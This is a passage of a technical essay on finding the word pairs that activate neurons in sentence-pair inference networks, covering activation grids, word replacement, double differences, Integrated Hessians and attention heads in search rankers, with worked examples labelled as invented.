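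Using the same cutoff of 1,000 for SNLI would be a mistake. Puri and colleagues searched about 89 million sentences, so their top 1,000 was roughly the top 0.001 per cent. In a set of 10,000 sentence pairs, the top 1,000 is a tenth of the data and may include many ordinary activations. The top 100 would be a more cautious choice.

Paulo and colleagues found that using the top examples often leads to concise, specific descriptions that fit those examples but miss the rest of the distribution. Sampling at random from a broader set produced descriptions that covered more kinds of example but sometimes fit the top ones less well. Sampling from each tenth of the distribution could make descriptions too broad to be meaningful.

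Several recent studies of sparse autoencoders combine strong and weak examples. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating examples into four bands by strength and takes five from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten top examples and adds five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.

These schemes don't transfer directly to an LSTM, whose neurons are almost never exactly zero. The lowest quarter of an LSTM neuron's maxima would mostly come from sentence pairs that lack the neuron's usual pattern. Those pairs are useful for contrast but shouldn't count as examples of what the neuron responds to. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also consider top examples especially sensible for ordinary neurons, whose activations are often noisy, and sample the whole distribution only for sparse features. For a grid network, it seems best to read the top 10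 or 20 examples first, then a random sample from the top 100 and a few sentence pairs from the middle of the ranking.

The exact number of examples matters less. Puri and colleagues gave a language model 5, 15 or 50 examples per neuron and asked it for a description. They measured how well text written from the description activated the neuron, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.63 with 5 examples, 0.67 with 15 and 0.69 with 50. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) notes that Delphi, an automated description tool, uses 40 examples by default, but that results are about the same with 10 to 60.

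Random sampling also makes the results depend partly on chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one language model that described features and another that scored the descriptions. When the researchers drew different examples from the same corpus, the average scores stayed similar. But for three of the four scores, the ten or twenty best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with those on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. It is therefore worth drawing at least two samples per neuron and reporting the corpus, the band and the number of examples.

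### Scaled values and negative activations

Dividing a neuron's activations by their maximum matters when researchers compare neurons or apply one threshold to all of them. It doesn't change the neuron's list of top pairs, because the activations stay in the same order. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, scaled activations this way and counted a language-model neuron as firing if its activation exceeded half its maximum.

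Scaling can also mislead, because a neuron that never exceeds 0.05 looks as active as one that reaches 3 once both have been scaled to a maximum of 1. Raw values preserve this difference, and they are what the pooling layer passes on. It is safest to rank and store raw values and to scale only for comparisons.

LSTM neurons can also have strongly negative activations. Puri and colleagues point out that most activation-based methods ignore patterns that a neuron encodes with negative values. In the last layer before max pooling, this matters little because those values almost never reach the classifier. The sentence pairs with the lowest maximum activation are more informative there, since they show what the classifier receives when the neuron's usual pattern is absent. In a lower block, or in a network without max pooling, the most negative cells are worth listing separately. Ranking by absolute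 value would mix strongly positive and strongly negative cells, which could make a neuron with two opposite roles look incoherent.

### Removing near-duplicates

SNLI contains many groups of similar sentence pairs. Each worker wrote three hypotheses for a premise, and the premises come from about 160,000 captions of about 30,000 photos, or roughly five per photo. One photo of a boy in a blue jacket could lead to about 15 sentence pairs. If those pairs fill most of a neuron's top 20, the list reflects the photo more than the neuron. Bowman and colleagues also found that a few workers reused one sentence for many premises.

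The simplest rule keeps only the highest-ranking sentence pair for each premise. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* applies a similar rule to longer texts, keeping one example per document. A stricter rule keeps one entry per photo, or one per pair of words, ignoring capitalization. Before running the model, Puri and colleagues deleted duplicate sentences, sentences that contained only numbers or symbols, and the shortest and longest 5 per cent of sentences.

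The removed entries are still useful. If (red, green) occurred under 30 different premises before the researcher merged them, that count is evidence about the neuron. If a premise has one hypothesis with a high activation and two with low ones, comparing the three hypotheses can show what affects the activation.

### Drawing the heat maps

A heat map of an activation grid has one sentence's words as rows and the other's as columns, with darker cells for higher activations. Strobelt and colleagues decided against heat maps for their tool, partly because colour conveys values poorly and partly because the layout wrongly suggests that neighbouring neurons are related. Only the objection about colour applies here, since both axes of a single neuron's grid follow word order. Printing the number in each cell solves that problem.

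All heat maps for one neuron should use the same colour scale. If each map has its own scale, every map has one very dark cell, even where the neuron is barely active. A few maps of randomly chosen sentence pairs help show how unusual the top pairs are.

### Why the peak may lie beside its cause

The words at the highest cell aren't always the ones that made the neuron active, because each summed activation can depend on every word in both sentences. Transformers have a similar problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that was active in passages about anatomy, but often at words such as "and" and "the".

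Consider an invented example with the premise "A man in a red shirt and black pants" and the hypothesis "The man wears a green shirt". A neuron has these activations in part of its grid, and is below 0.10 everywhere else:

| | a | green | shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| **shirt** | 0.07 | 0.40 | **0.51** |
| **and** | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| **black** | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
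| **pants** | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The peak is at (shirt, shirt), so that word pair would enter the list. A researcher who saw several such entries might conclude that the neuron detects repeated words or matching garments, but it could equally detect clashing colours and peak one step after the colour in each sentence.

In the tightly coupled LSTM, the memory can be larger at (shirt, shirt) than at (red, green), where the colours met, even if the word "shirt" adds nothing. Suppose that in the first pass, the memory at (red, green) is 0.30 and all forget gates are 0.8. The cells (red, shirt) and (shirt, green) each inherit 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. The cell (shirt, shirt) inherits from both, so its memory is 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.24, or about 0.38. The memory grows on this diagonal step whenever the forget gates exceed about 0.71. Gates differ from cell to cell, so the peak may also be further away.

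If the researcher has stored the four passes separately, they offer a clue:

| Pass | Activation at (red, green) | Activation at (shirt, shirt) | Colours read by the time it reaches (shirt, shirt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | red, green |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | red |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | black |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | black, green |
| Sum | 0.42 | 0.51 | |

At (red, green), all four passes have read both words, but at (shirt, shirt), only the first has read both "red" and "green". That pass supplies 0.36 of the 0.51, which suggests but doesn't prove that the colours are responsible. The breakdown also works only in the lowest block of a stacked network, because the inputs to every higher block already depend on all the words.

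### Replacing one word at a time

A more direct test is to change one word, run the network again and see how far the activation falls. Foote and colleagues automated this test for neurons in language models. They start at the token with the highest activation and add the preceding tokens one by one until the activation reaches at least half its original value. They then replace each of these tokens with padding and measure the effect on the activation. Finally, they use a small language model to generate substitutes for the important tokens and keep those that preserve at least half of the activation.

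The replacement step carries over to a grid network, but the researcher should record both the activation at the original peak and the new maximum, because the peak may move. For the invented sentence pair, the results might be:

| Replacement | Activation at (shirt, shirt) | Highest activation in the grid | Fall in the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 | |
| Premise: red → cotton | 0.14 | 0.19 | 63% |
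| Premise: shirt → jacket | 0.44 | 0.45 | 12% |
| Premise: black → cotton | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2% |
| Premise: pants → boots | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0% |
| Hypothesis: green → cotton | 0.11 | 0.16 | 69% |
| Hypothesis: shirt → jacket | 0.43 | 0.44 | 14% |

The activation depends mainly on "red" and "green" and hardly at all on the words at the peak, so the entry for this sentence pair should be (red, green), with a note that the peak was at (shirt, shirt).

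The choice of substitute affects the result. Padding has no meaning, but it may never have appeared mid-sentence in training. An ordinary word keeps the sentence natural but can bring in a new relation. "Blue" would be a poor substitute for "red" here, because it also clashes with "green". Trying several substitutes and averaging the results reduces this risk. Replacing a word is better than deleting it, because deletion shifts all the later cells.

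Single replacements can miss a cause that occurs twice. If the premise were "A man in a red shirt and red pants", changing either "red" might have little effect because the other would keep the neuron active. The researcher would then have to change both together to see that they matter. Single replacements also cannot show whether the neuron needs the two colours in combination or adds up a separate response to each, so the double difference is used to test this.

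The test takes little compute. Sentence pairs average about 22 tokens, so testing every token in the top 20 pairs of all 50 neurons takes about 22,400 runs, little more than twice the number needed to record the development set.

### From a cell to a phrase

Each cell corresponds to a pair of single words, but a phrase pair such as (red shirt, green shirt) is often easier to understand. Researchers can expand word pairs into phrase pairs in several ways, and they should choose one in advance and apply it to every entry.

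The quickest method is to draw a rectangle around all the cells that exceed half the peak. In the invented grid, the peak is 0.51, so the threshold is about 0.26, and the rectangle covers "red shirt and black" in the premise and "green shirt" in the hypothesis. The premise part isn't a proper phrase, and it includes "black" only because memory persists after the peak.

Adding context works better. The researcher runs the network on only the two words at the peak, then adds neighbouring words on either side until the activation reaches half its original value. For example, "shirt" and "shirt" might give 0.07, "red shirt" and "shirt" 0.12, and "red shirt" and "green shirt" 0.46, so the entry becomes (red shirt, green shirt). Such fragments somewhat resemble the training data of a network trained on SNLI, since the parser that Bowman and colleagues used labelled about a quarter of the premises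 as something other than full sentences. This method always keeps the words at the peak, so the replacement test is still needed to show that "shirt" contributes little.

A parser can supply the phrase boundaries. Na and colleagues parsed each unit's top sentences and treated every word and grammatical phrase as a candidate. They repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence, ran the network on the result, and kept the three candidates with the highest activation for each unit. SNLI comes with parses, so a researcher can list the phrases containing each responsible word, such as "red", "a red shirt" and "a red shirt and black pants", and pair them with the corresponding phrases from the hypothesis. Repeating the phrases would be unwise in a grid network because each repetition creates extra word pairs. It is better to present each phrase pair once and choose the shortest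 pair that retains most of the activation.

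## Finding word pairs when the network has no grid

In a grid network, the most active cell corresponds to a pair of words. Without a grid, a researcher can still rank sentence pairs by activation, but then has to work out which words in the two sentences caused the high value.

### Matching words through a shared cell

In *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2015) studied a separate-encoder network for web search. One LSTM turns the query into a vector, another does the same for a web page's title, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. They trained the network on 200,000 queries, each paired with a title that a user had clicked. Training raised the clicked title's score relative to the scores of four unclicked titles.

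The network they analysed has 32 cells. For each text, they took the 10 cells that were most active at the end and traced their activations back over the words. They counted a word as detected by a cell if the cell's activation changed enough at that word, but they don't specify how much is enough. They read each text in both directions and called a word a keyword if more than four of the 10 cells detected it in each direction. The first word read in each direction has no count, because activations start at zero and nearly always jump at that word.

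For the query "hotels in shanghai", the rule gives a sensible result. Six cells detect "hotels", seven detect "shanghai", and none detects "in". The counts for a matching title are much less tidy:

| Word | Cells, left to right | Cells, right to left |
|---|---|---|
| shanghai | – | 4 |
| hotels | 4 | 6 |
| accommodation | 3 | 5 |
| hotel | 8 | 4 |
| in | 1 | 5 |
| shanghai | 8 | 1 |
| discount | 5 | 7 |
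| and | 3 | 5 |
| reservation | 4 | – |

Applied strictly, the rule selects only "discount", which Palangi and colleagues elsewhere list among the words that the input gates suppress. A word that causes a jump has changed a cell, but it may still matter little to the score.

They also listed the keywords that individual cells detected in queries about food and health, using the five most active cells for each query. Cell 26's keywords included "pizza", "chicken", "sausage" and "recipes", but also "whiter", from a query about teeth. Cells 2 and 6 detected words such as "infection" and "pregnancy". The displayed queries cover only food and health, so we can't tell from the list whether cell 26 also responds to other topics, such as gardening.

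A researcher can turn such lists into word pairs by pairing the words that cells with the same number detect in the two texts. If the query is "fried chicken" and the title is "smoked turkey recipes", cell 26 might give the pair (chicken, recipes). The two LSTMs have separate weights, but cosine similarity multiplies cell 26 of the query by cell 26 of the title, so training gives the two cells compatible roles.

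This method finds word pairs only indirectly, because the cell's activation for the query is the same whatever the title and so can't respond to a relation between the two. The words are combined only when the query's and title's activations are multiplied. If "chicken" raises the query's cell by 0.4 and "recipes" raises the title's cell by 0.5, the two words together contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 before the cosine's scaling. The same calculation applies to every other combination, so two food words in the query and three in the title make six pairs, however loosely the words are related. On SNLI, if a cell responded equally to all colour words, (red, green) and (red, red) would contribute the same amount.

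A neuron that detects clashing colours can exist only after the network combines the two sentence vectors, for example in the three layers that Bowman and colleagues placed on top of their encoders. Such a neuron has a single activation for the whole sentence pair, so the researcher needs another way to find the words that activate it.

### The double difference

The double difference compares four runs of the network. Let $f$ be the neuron's activation, $a$ a word in the premise and $b$ a word in the hypothesis:

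$D(a,b) = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{without } a) - f(\text{without } b) + f(\text{without both})$

Here is an invented example, where $a$ is "red" and $b$ is "green":

| Premise | Hypothesis | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A man in a red shirt | The man wears a green shirt | 0.60 |
| A man in a shirt | The man wears a green shirt | 0.15 |
| A man in a red shirt | The man wears a shirt | 0.20 |
| A man in a shirt | The man wears a shirt | 0.10 |

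The double difference is 0.60 − 0.15 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.35. Adding "red" raises the activation by 0.10 when "green" is absent and by 0.45 when "green" is present. The difference between these increases, 0.35, is the effect of having both words together. If the effects of the two words simply added up, the first row would be 0.25 and the double difference would be zero.

The result can also be negative. If either colour alone activated the neuron almost as strongly as both together, the values might be 0.60 − 0.55 − 0.55 + 0.10 = −0.40. Both words matter in that case, but each makes the other largely redundant. All four activations are therefore worth keeping, not only the final number.

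For a neuron inside one of two separate encoders, the double difference between the sentences is always zero, because changing the other sentence does not affect the neuron. The calculation is useful only for neurons that come after the network combines the sentences.

Repeating the test for every word pair produces a table with the same shape as an activation grid, but its entries are effects, not activations. A premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8 require 15 × 9 = 135 runs, including those that remove only one word or none. Each run gives the activations of all neurons. Testing only nouns, verbs and adjectives takes far fewer runs. With five such words in the premise and three in the hypothesis, 24 are enough.

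In a cross-encoder, the neuron has an activation at every token, so the researcher must also choose which one to use. The highest activation over all tokens is the simplest choice, because deleting a word shifts the positions of the later tokens. If the network splits a word into several pieces, the researcher should delete them all together.

### What deletion breaks

Adjectives are the easiest words to delete because the sentence usually stays grammatical without them. Deleting "shirt", however, turns the premise into "A man in a red", and deleting "wears" turns the hypothesis into "The man a green shirt". Ordinary captions contain few such sentences, so in a network trained on them, the neuron's activation may change simply because the input is odd.

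Deleting a word can also change the relation between the two sentences. "A man in a red shirt" contradicts "The man wears a green shirt" but entails "The man wears a shirt". So the 0.20 in the third row might be low because "green" is missing, or because the neuron is less active for entailments in general. Deleting "not" would be worse, since it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

Replacing the words solves the grammar and length problems, but in the fourth run the two substitutes form a word pair of their own. If "cotton" replaces both colours, that run contains a repeated word, and a neuron that responds to repetition would distort the result. "Cotton" and "wool" would also be a poor choice because they name conflicting materials. Substitutes with little connection, such as "cotton" and "new", are safer. BERT-style transformers also have a special token that stands in for hidden words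 during pre-training, but a network fine-tuned on complete sentences may no longer handle it normally.

### Integrated Hessians

Gradient methods avoid choosing which words to delete. They move the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the actual sentences and measure how sensitive the output is along the way. One such method, integrated gradients, gives each input feature a share of the output. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applied it twice to obtain a value for each pair of features, a method they call Integrated Hessians. For two different features $i$ and $j$:

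$\Gamma_{ij} = \Delta_i \, \Delta_j \int_0^1 \int_0^1 s t \; H_{ij}(x' + s t \Delta) \; ds \, dt$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\Delta = x - x'$ is their difference. The product $st$ sets the position on the path from the baseline to the input. $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the output $f$ with respect to features $i$ and $j$. It measures how much the effect of feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes, so it is zero if the two effects add up. Each word enters the network as a vector, so the value for a word pair is the sum over all pairs of coordinates, one from each word. The values for all feature pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which provides a check on the numerical calculation.

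Integrated Hessians and the double difference give different numbers. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0, the double difference is 1. Integrated Hessians assigns 0.25 to the pair (1, 2), 0.25 to (2, 1), and 0.25 to each feature paired with itself. A researcher comparing word pairs should therefore use one method throughout.

Janizek and colleagues tried the method on film reviews. A transformer rated "this movie was not bad" as positive, and a weaker convolutional network rated it as negative. In the transformer, "not" and "bad" interacted positively, whereas the interactions in the convolutional network were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In another review, "painfully" counted as negative on its own but interacted positively with "funny".

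They also found that negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively with one another. One such adjective is enough to make a phrase negative, so each further one adds less. This same redundancy gives the double difference the opposite sign to the words' own effects. A strong interaction between two words therefore doesn't always mean that the network responds specifically to their combination.

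These examples use pairs within one sentence, but the formula applies equally to pairs that span two sentences. For NLI, the researcher would keep only the values for pairs of a premise word and a hypothesis word.

The method requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks that use ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation without retraining the network. LSTMs don't have this problem because their functions are already smooth.

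In timing tests on a small network, Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods with few features but more practical with many. The existing methods need separate runs, and the number of runs grows at least with the square of the number of features, whereas Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives, many of which a graphics processor can calculate in parallel. On simulated data with 20 known interactions, Integrated Hessians identified the largest ones more quickly than all but one of the other methods. The exception was an approximate method that took far more computation.

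### Pair attribution for Siamese encoders

Separate-encoder networks whose encoders share their weights are called Siamese. They allow a simpler calculation, which Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) derived in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*. They start from a double difference for whole sentences. With reference inputs $r_a$ and $r_b$ in place of deletion, and the arguments in a consistent order, it is:

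$f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \sum_{ij} (a - r_a)_i \, (J_a^T J_b)_{ij} \, (b - r_b)_j$

The left side applies to any model with two inputs, but the right side requires the score to be the dot product of two sentence vectors. $J_a$ contains the sensitivity of every coordinate of the first sentence's vector to every input coordinate, averaged along the path from the reference to the sentence, and $J_b$ contains the same for the second sentence. Adding the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table with one row per token of the first sentence and one column per token of the second.

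Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens as the reference and shift all sentence vectors so that the reference becomes zero. The three terms that contain a reference then become zero too, and the table adds up to the score itself. But they must first modify and fine-tune the network. They also replace cosine similarity with a dot product in the score to be explained. Their best modified network was slightly less accurate on a sentence-similarity benchmark, with a rank correlation of 85.9 against 87.6 for the standard version (on a scale up to 100).

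The number of steps needed along the path depends on the layer. Attributing the score to the vectors in layer 9 took 50 steps for an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and for earlier layers of the same network, even 2,500 steps were not enough. In another network of the same depth, the errors for all layers had started to converge by 2,500 steps, and the error for the input vectors was about 0.01. Deeper layers need fewer steps, but the vector at a token there already contains information from the rest of its sentence. A high value for two tokens can therefore be due to their neighbours, just as a peak in an activation grid can be next to its cause.

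In one example, the table links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. Over 1,000 test examples, the largest 5 per cent of values added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. It fell below 5 per cent only when the sum included at least 78 per cent of the token pairs. A short list of top word pairs can therefore mislead readers about what produced a particular score. Möller and colleagues also caution that the values show which pairs matter but not why.

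### Aiming the method at a hidden neuron

Both methods normally explain the network's output, but Integrated Hessians requires only that $f$ be differentiable along the path. A researcher can therefore set $f$ to the activation of neuron $k$ in a hidden layer and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. The word-pair values then explain why this neuron is active, regardless of the neuron's effect on the output.

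If the neuron has an activation at every token, it is best to fix the token first, usually the one with the highest activation. If $f$ instead takes the maximum over all tokens, the location of the maximum may switch along the path, and second derivatives miss the abrupt change. All the values should add up to the neuron's activation minus its activation at the baseline. If they don't, the path needs more steps.

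The Siamese method can also isolate one coordinate of the sentence vectors. The product $J_a^T J_b$ is a sum over all coordinates, and keeping only the term for coordinate $k$ gives a table for that neuron. But each entry in this table is the product of two numbers, one for each token. If "recipes" has twice the value of "turkey" in the row for "chicken", it also has twice the value in every other nonzero row. This is the same cell-matching problem as in the network of Palangi and colleagues. A pattern specific to certain pairs can arise only when the table combines several coordinates, or when the neuron is in a layer after the two vectors are combined.

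### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Attention weights are easy to obtain, because a network with word-by-word attention, like every attention layer of a cross-encoder, already computes one for each pair of tokens. These weights determine how much information one token receives from another, but not which neurons use that information or whether it makes them more or less active. The weights for each receiving token also usually add up to 1, so some tokens must get high weights even when nothing matches.

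*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compares attention weights with human judgement on NLI. The network uses two LSTM encoders with shared weights. An attention layer compares each word's hidden vector with the final vector of the other sentence. Each word therefore has only one attention weight, so the weights don't identify word pairs. The human judgements come from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the words that explain the label, about 18 per cent of all words.

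For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues also scored each word by summing the similarity of its word vector to the vectors of the content words in the other sentence. On the entailment pairs of the test set, this score matched the human highlights better than attention did. The attention weights were scattered and fell mostly on punctuation and words such as "the". When the researchers treated words with a similarity score above 0.7 as the correct answer, the human highlights reached 0.65 on a measure where chance is 0.5, while attention reached 0.56.

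The study tests whether attention weights make sense to people (plausibility), not whether they reflect how the network reaches its answer (faithfulness). The LSTM's hidden vector at "the" includes information from earlier words, so giving it a high weight may be useful for the prediction. But a researcher who listed the words with the highest weights would still get a misleading list. Whether attention weights are faithful is also disputed. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which very different attention weights led to similar predictions, along with a reply that this doesn't make the original weights meaningless.

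### Matching heads in search rankers

Attention is more informative when researchers combine it with experiments on the network. Most recent work concerns cross-encoders that rank search results by scoring how relevant a passage is to a query. Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own table of weights.

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, examined MiniLM, a small cross-encoder. BM25 is a classic ranking formula that counts query words in a passage, gives rare words more weight, reduces the benefit of repetition, and penalises long passages. To find where the network does something similar, they used pairs of nearly identical passages. One passage was "Quebec is a small city in Canada." The other added either "Quebec" or the related word "Toronto" at the end. They copied the activations of single heads from the run with the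 extra word into the run without it, held other components fixed, and measured the effect on later heads and on the score.

Lu and colleagues identified 13 "matching heads" in the first nine layers. In these heads, tokens give high weights to identical tokens and lower weights to tokens with similar meanings. The correlation between attention weight and similarity of meaning was 0.50 in the matching heads and 0.13 in the others. When they replaced the output of all 13 with an average, the mean score of passages with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. Two later heads spread the matching information among the query tokens, and four more pass it to the token at the start of the sequence, from which the network computes the score.

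Lu and colleagues then tried to reproduce the network's scores with a linear formula based on the weights in the matching heads and a measure of word rarity that they found in the word vectors. Across 12 datasets, the formula's median correlation with the network's scores was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. Word matching thus accounts for much of the score, but not all. They analysed only attention heads and left the feed-forward layers, where most neurons are, for later research.

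*Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in a larger network, MonoBERT. Attention heads in the early and middle layers match identical terms, while later ones match words by their meaning in context. But blocking attention from query tokens to passage tokens, or the reverse, hardly affected the ranking. The quality measure fell from 0.81 to 0.80 in one case and 0.79 in the other, and neither drop is statistically significant. A random order scores 0.48. Information that normally flows in one direction can apparently take another route, so blocking a single route may make a word pair look less important than it is.

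*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extended the work to three cross-encoders and ten datasets, six of them from domains outside the networks' ranking training. The study compared each head's attention for relevant passages and for randomly chosen ones. In MiniLM, head 9 in layer 4 and head 9 in layer 7 stood out as detectors of identical words. Lu and colleagues had named both among the three most important matching heads. Because two different methods identified the same heads, the evidence is stronger than either list of attention patterns alone.

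Some heads are better than others at telling relevant matches from irrelevant ones. In the large version of MonoBERT, the two most distinctive heads no longer stood out when the irrelevant passages shared many words with the query. They seem to respond to overlapping words whether or not the passage answers the query.

In all three networks, the query and the passage exchange information mainly in the early and middle layers. This information then collects in the query tokens and reaches the starting token only in the last few layers. The early and middle layers are therefore a more promising place to look for neurons that respond to particular word pairs. An activation at the starting token in the last layer may combine the results of many matches. *MICE* (2026) uses the same kind of analysis, blocking interactions to find out which ones a cross-encoder can do without.

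The 2026 study also includes individual feed-forward neurons. Vast and colleagues score each neuron $y$ by how much of the change in the output passes through it as the input moves from a baseline to the actual text:

$\mathrm{NIG}^{y} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial \gamma_y(t)} \, \frac{\partial \gamma_y(t)}{\partial t} \, dt$

Here $P$ is the output, $\gamma_y(t)$ is the neuron's activation at point $t$ on the path, and the researchers add the scores over all tokens. In MiniLM, many neurons ranked in the top 1 per cent on every dataset. In both versions of MonoBERT, almost no neurons ranked that high on all the datasets from other domains. A neuron that looks important on one corpus may therefore matter much less on another.

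The scores measure importance but don't show what a neuron responds to, and Vast and colleagues warn that a high score may not mean the component carries relevant information. They looked for word matches in the attention heads, not in the feed-forward neurons. A natural next step would be to calculate double differences for the highest-scoring neurons in the early and middle layers. For NLI, a researcher would have to start from a network trained on that task, because ranking search results rarely requires distinguishing a contradiction from any other passage on the same topic.

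## Does the neuron respond to a relation or to a single word?

Suppose a neuron's top pairs are (red, green), (red, blue) and (red, white), with the premise word first. The neuron may respond to clashing colours or only to "red" in the premise. The list looks the same in both cases, because every entry pairs a premise word with some word from the hypothesis. A researcher has to run the network on new sentence pairs to tell the two cases apart.

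### Why single words matter so much in SNLI

A network trained on SNLI can gain accuracy by learning detectors for single words, because the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Two studies showed this with classifiers given only the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0 per cent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it reached 53.9 and 52.3 per cent. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It was more accurate than always choosing the most common label on six of them, and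 reached 69.0 per cent on SNLI.

The clues come from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses:

| Label | Telltale words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors | Replacing a specific word with a general one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, because | Adding a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Denying the scene or naming something that conflicts with it |

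Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits, because the sample hypothesis for the two running dogs contains both "animals" and "outdoors". Each telltale word is fairly rare, so a classifier needs many of them to do well. For example, none of the five strongest contradiction words appears in more than 3.2 per cent of contradictions.

Poliak and colleagues calculated how often hypotheses containing a particular word have each label. All 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88 per cent of those with "sleeping" and 84 per cent of those with "cat". Saying that someone is sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and mentioning a cat is an easy way to contradict one of the many photos of dogs.

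Two neurons in the Deep Fusion table may respond to a single word rather than a relation. Neuron 5, supposedly for different things of the same type, has (dog, cat) and (retriever, cat) in its list. Neuron 11, supposedly for lexical entailment, has (street, outside) and (grass, outside), and "outside" is among the five strongest entailment words in SNLI. A response to "cat" or "outside" in the hypothesis would explain half of each neuron's list, but not all of it.

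To find out how much full networks depend on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into pairs that fastText had labelled correctly (easy) and the rest (hard). ESIM, an LSTM network with attention, scored 92.6 per cent on the easy pairs and 71.3 per cent on the hard ones. Two other networks had similar gaps. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that these networks rely heavily on the clues. The gap suggests this but doesn't prove it, because some easy pairs are easy for a good reason, as "animal" does follow from "dog". A score of 71.3 per cent on the hard pairs would also be difficult to reach without using the premise. A trained network therefore probably has some neurons that compare the sentences and others that respond to only one of them.

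### Shuffling the partner

The simplest test keeps one sentence and replaces the other. The researcher runs the premise of a top pair with, say, 50 random hypotheses from other photos, and then runs the original hypothesis with 50 random premises. If the activation stays high with the random hypotheses, the premise alone is enough to cause it.

Here are invented results for "A man in a red shirt" and "The man wears a green shirt":

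| Sentences | Clash detector | Detector of "red" in the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same premise, random hypotheses (average) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Same hypothesis, random premises (average) | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The clash detector's average activation is higher with random premises than with random hypotheses because SNLI premises often mention a colour, usually one other than green. So it helps to read the replacements that keep the activation high as well as calculate the average.

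Shuffling, unlike deleting words, leaves every sentence intact. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about video with sound. Replacing the video with one from another example reduced accuracy much more than replacing the audio did, even for questions meant to require both, so the answers depended more on the video.

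*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) provides a more exact version for models that take an image and a text. It finds the closest approximation to the model that merely adds a number for the image to a number for the text. For a neuron in a sentence-pair network, the researcher would run every premise $p$ with every hypothesis $h$ and calculate:

$\hat{f}(p,h) = \bar{f}(p) + \bar{f}(h) - \bar{f}$

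Here $\bar{f}(p)$ is the neuron's average activation for premise $p$ over all hypotheses, $\bar{f}(h)$ is its average for hypothesis $h$ over all premises, and $\bar{f}$ is its average over all premise-hypothesis pairs. The difference between the actual activation and $\hat{f}(p,h)$ is the part that depends on the combination of the two sentences. With 100 sentence pairs, this takes 10,000 runs, as many as it takes to record the whole development set.

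A large drop in activation after shuffling shows that the partner sentence matters, but not why it matters. The activation of a neuron that responds to a shared topic would also drop, because random sentences usually describe a different scene.

### Swapping the two sentences

Swapping the premise and hypothesis shows whether it matters which sentence contains which word. Two colours clash in either order, so a clash detector should stay active after the swap, but a detector of "red" in the premise should not. Entailment usually holds in only one direction, since someone outside may not be on a street. If neuron 11 responds to lexical entailment, its activation should fall when (street, outside) becomes (outside, street). If the activation stays the same, the neuron may respond to any two related words.

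*What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (2018) used this test on whole networks. If one sentence contradicts another, the reverse is also true, so swapping them should not affect accuracy on contradictions. Yet the accuracy of five networks on contradictions fell by between 5 and 18 percentage points on the test set. Part of that drop may be because SNLI premises are much longer than hypotheses, which makes a swapped pair look unlike the training data. Sentences of similar length and form are therefore better for testing a neuron.

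Swapping also has a blind spot. A neuron that responds to "red" in either sentence stays active after the swap, although it compares nothing.

### Four combinations of two colours

A two-by-two design varies both words while keeping the rest of the sentences constant. The premise is "A man in a ___ shirt", the hypothesis is "The man wears a ___ shirt", and each blank is either "red" or "green". The table gives invented activations for three possible neurons:

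| Premise colour, hypothesis colour | Clash detector | "Red" in the premise | "Red" in either sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (red, green) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (green, red) | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
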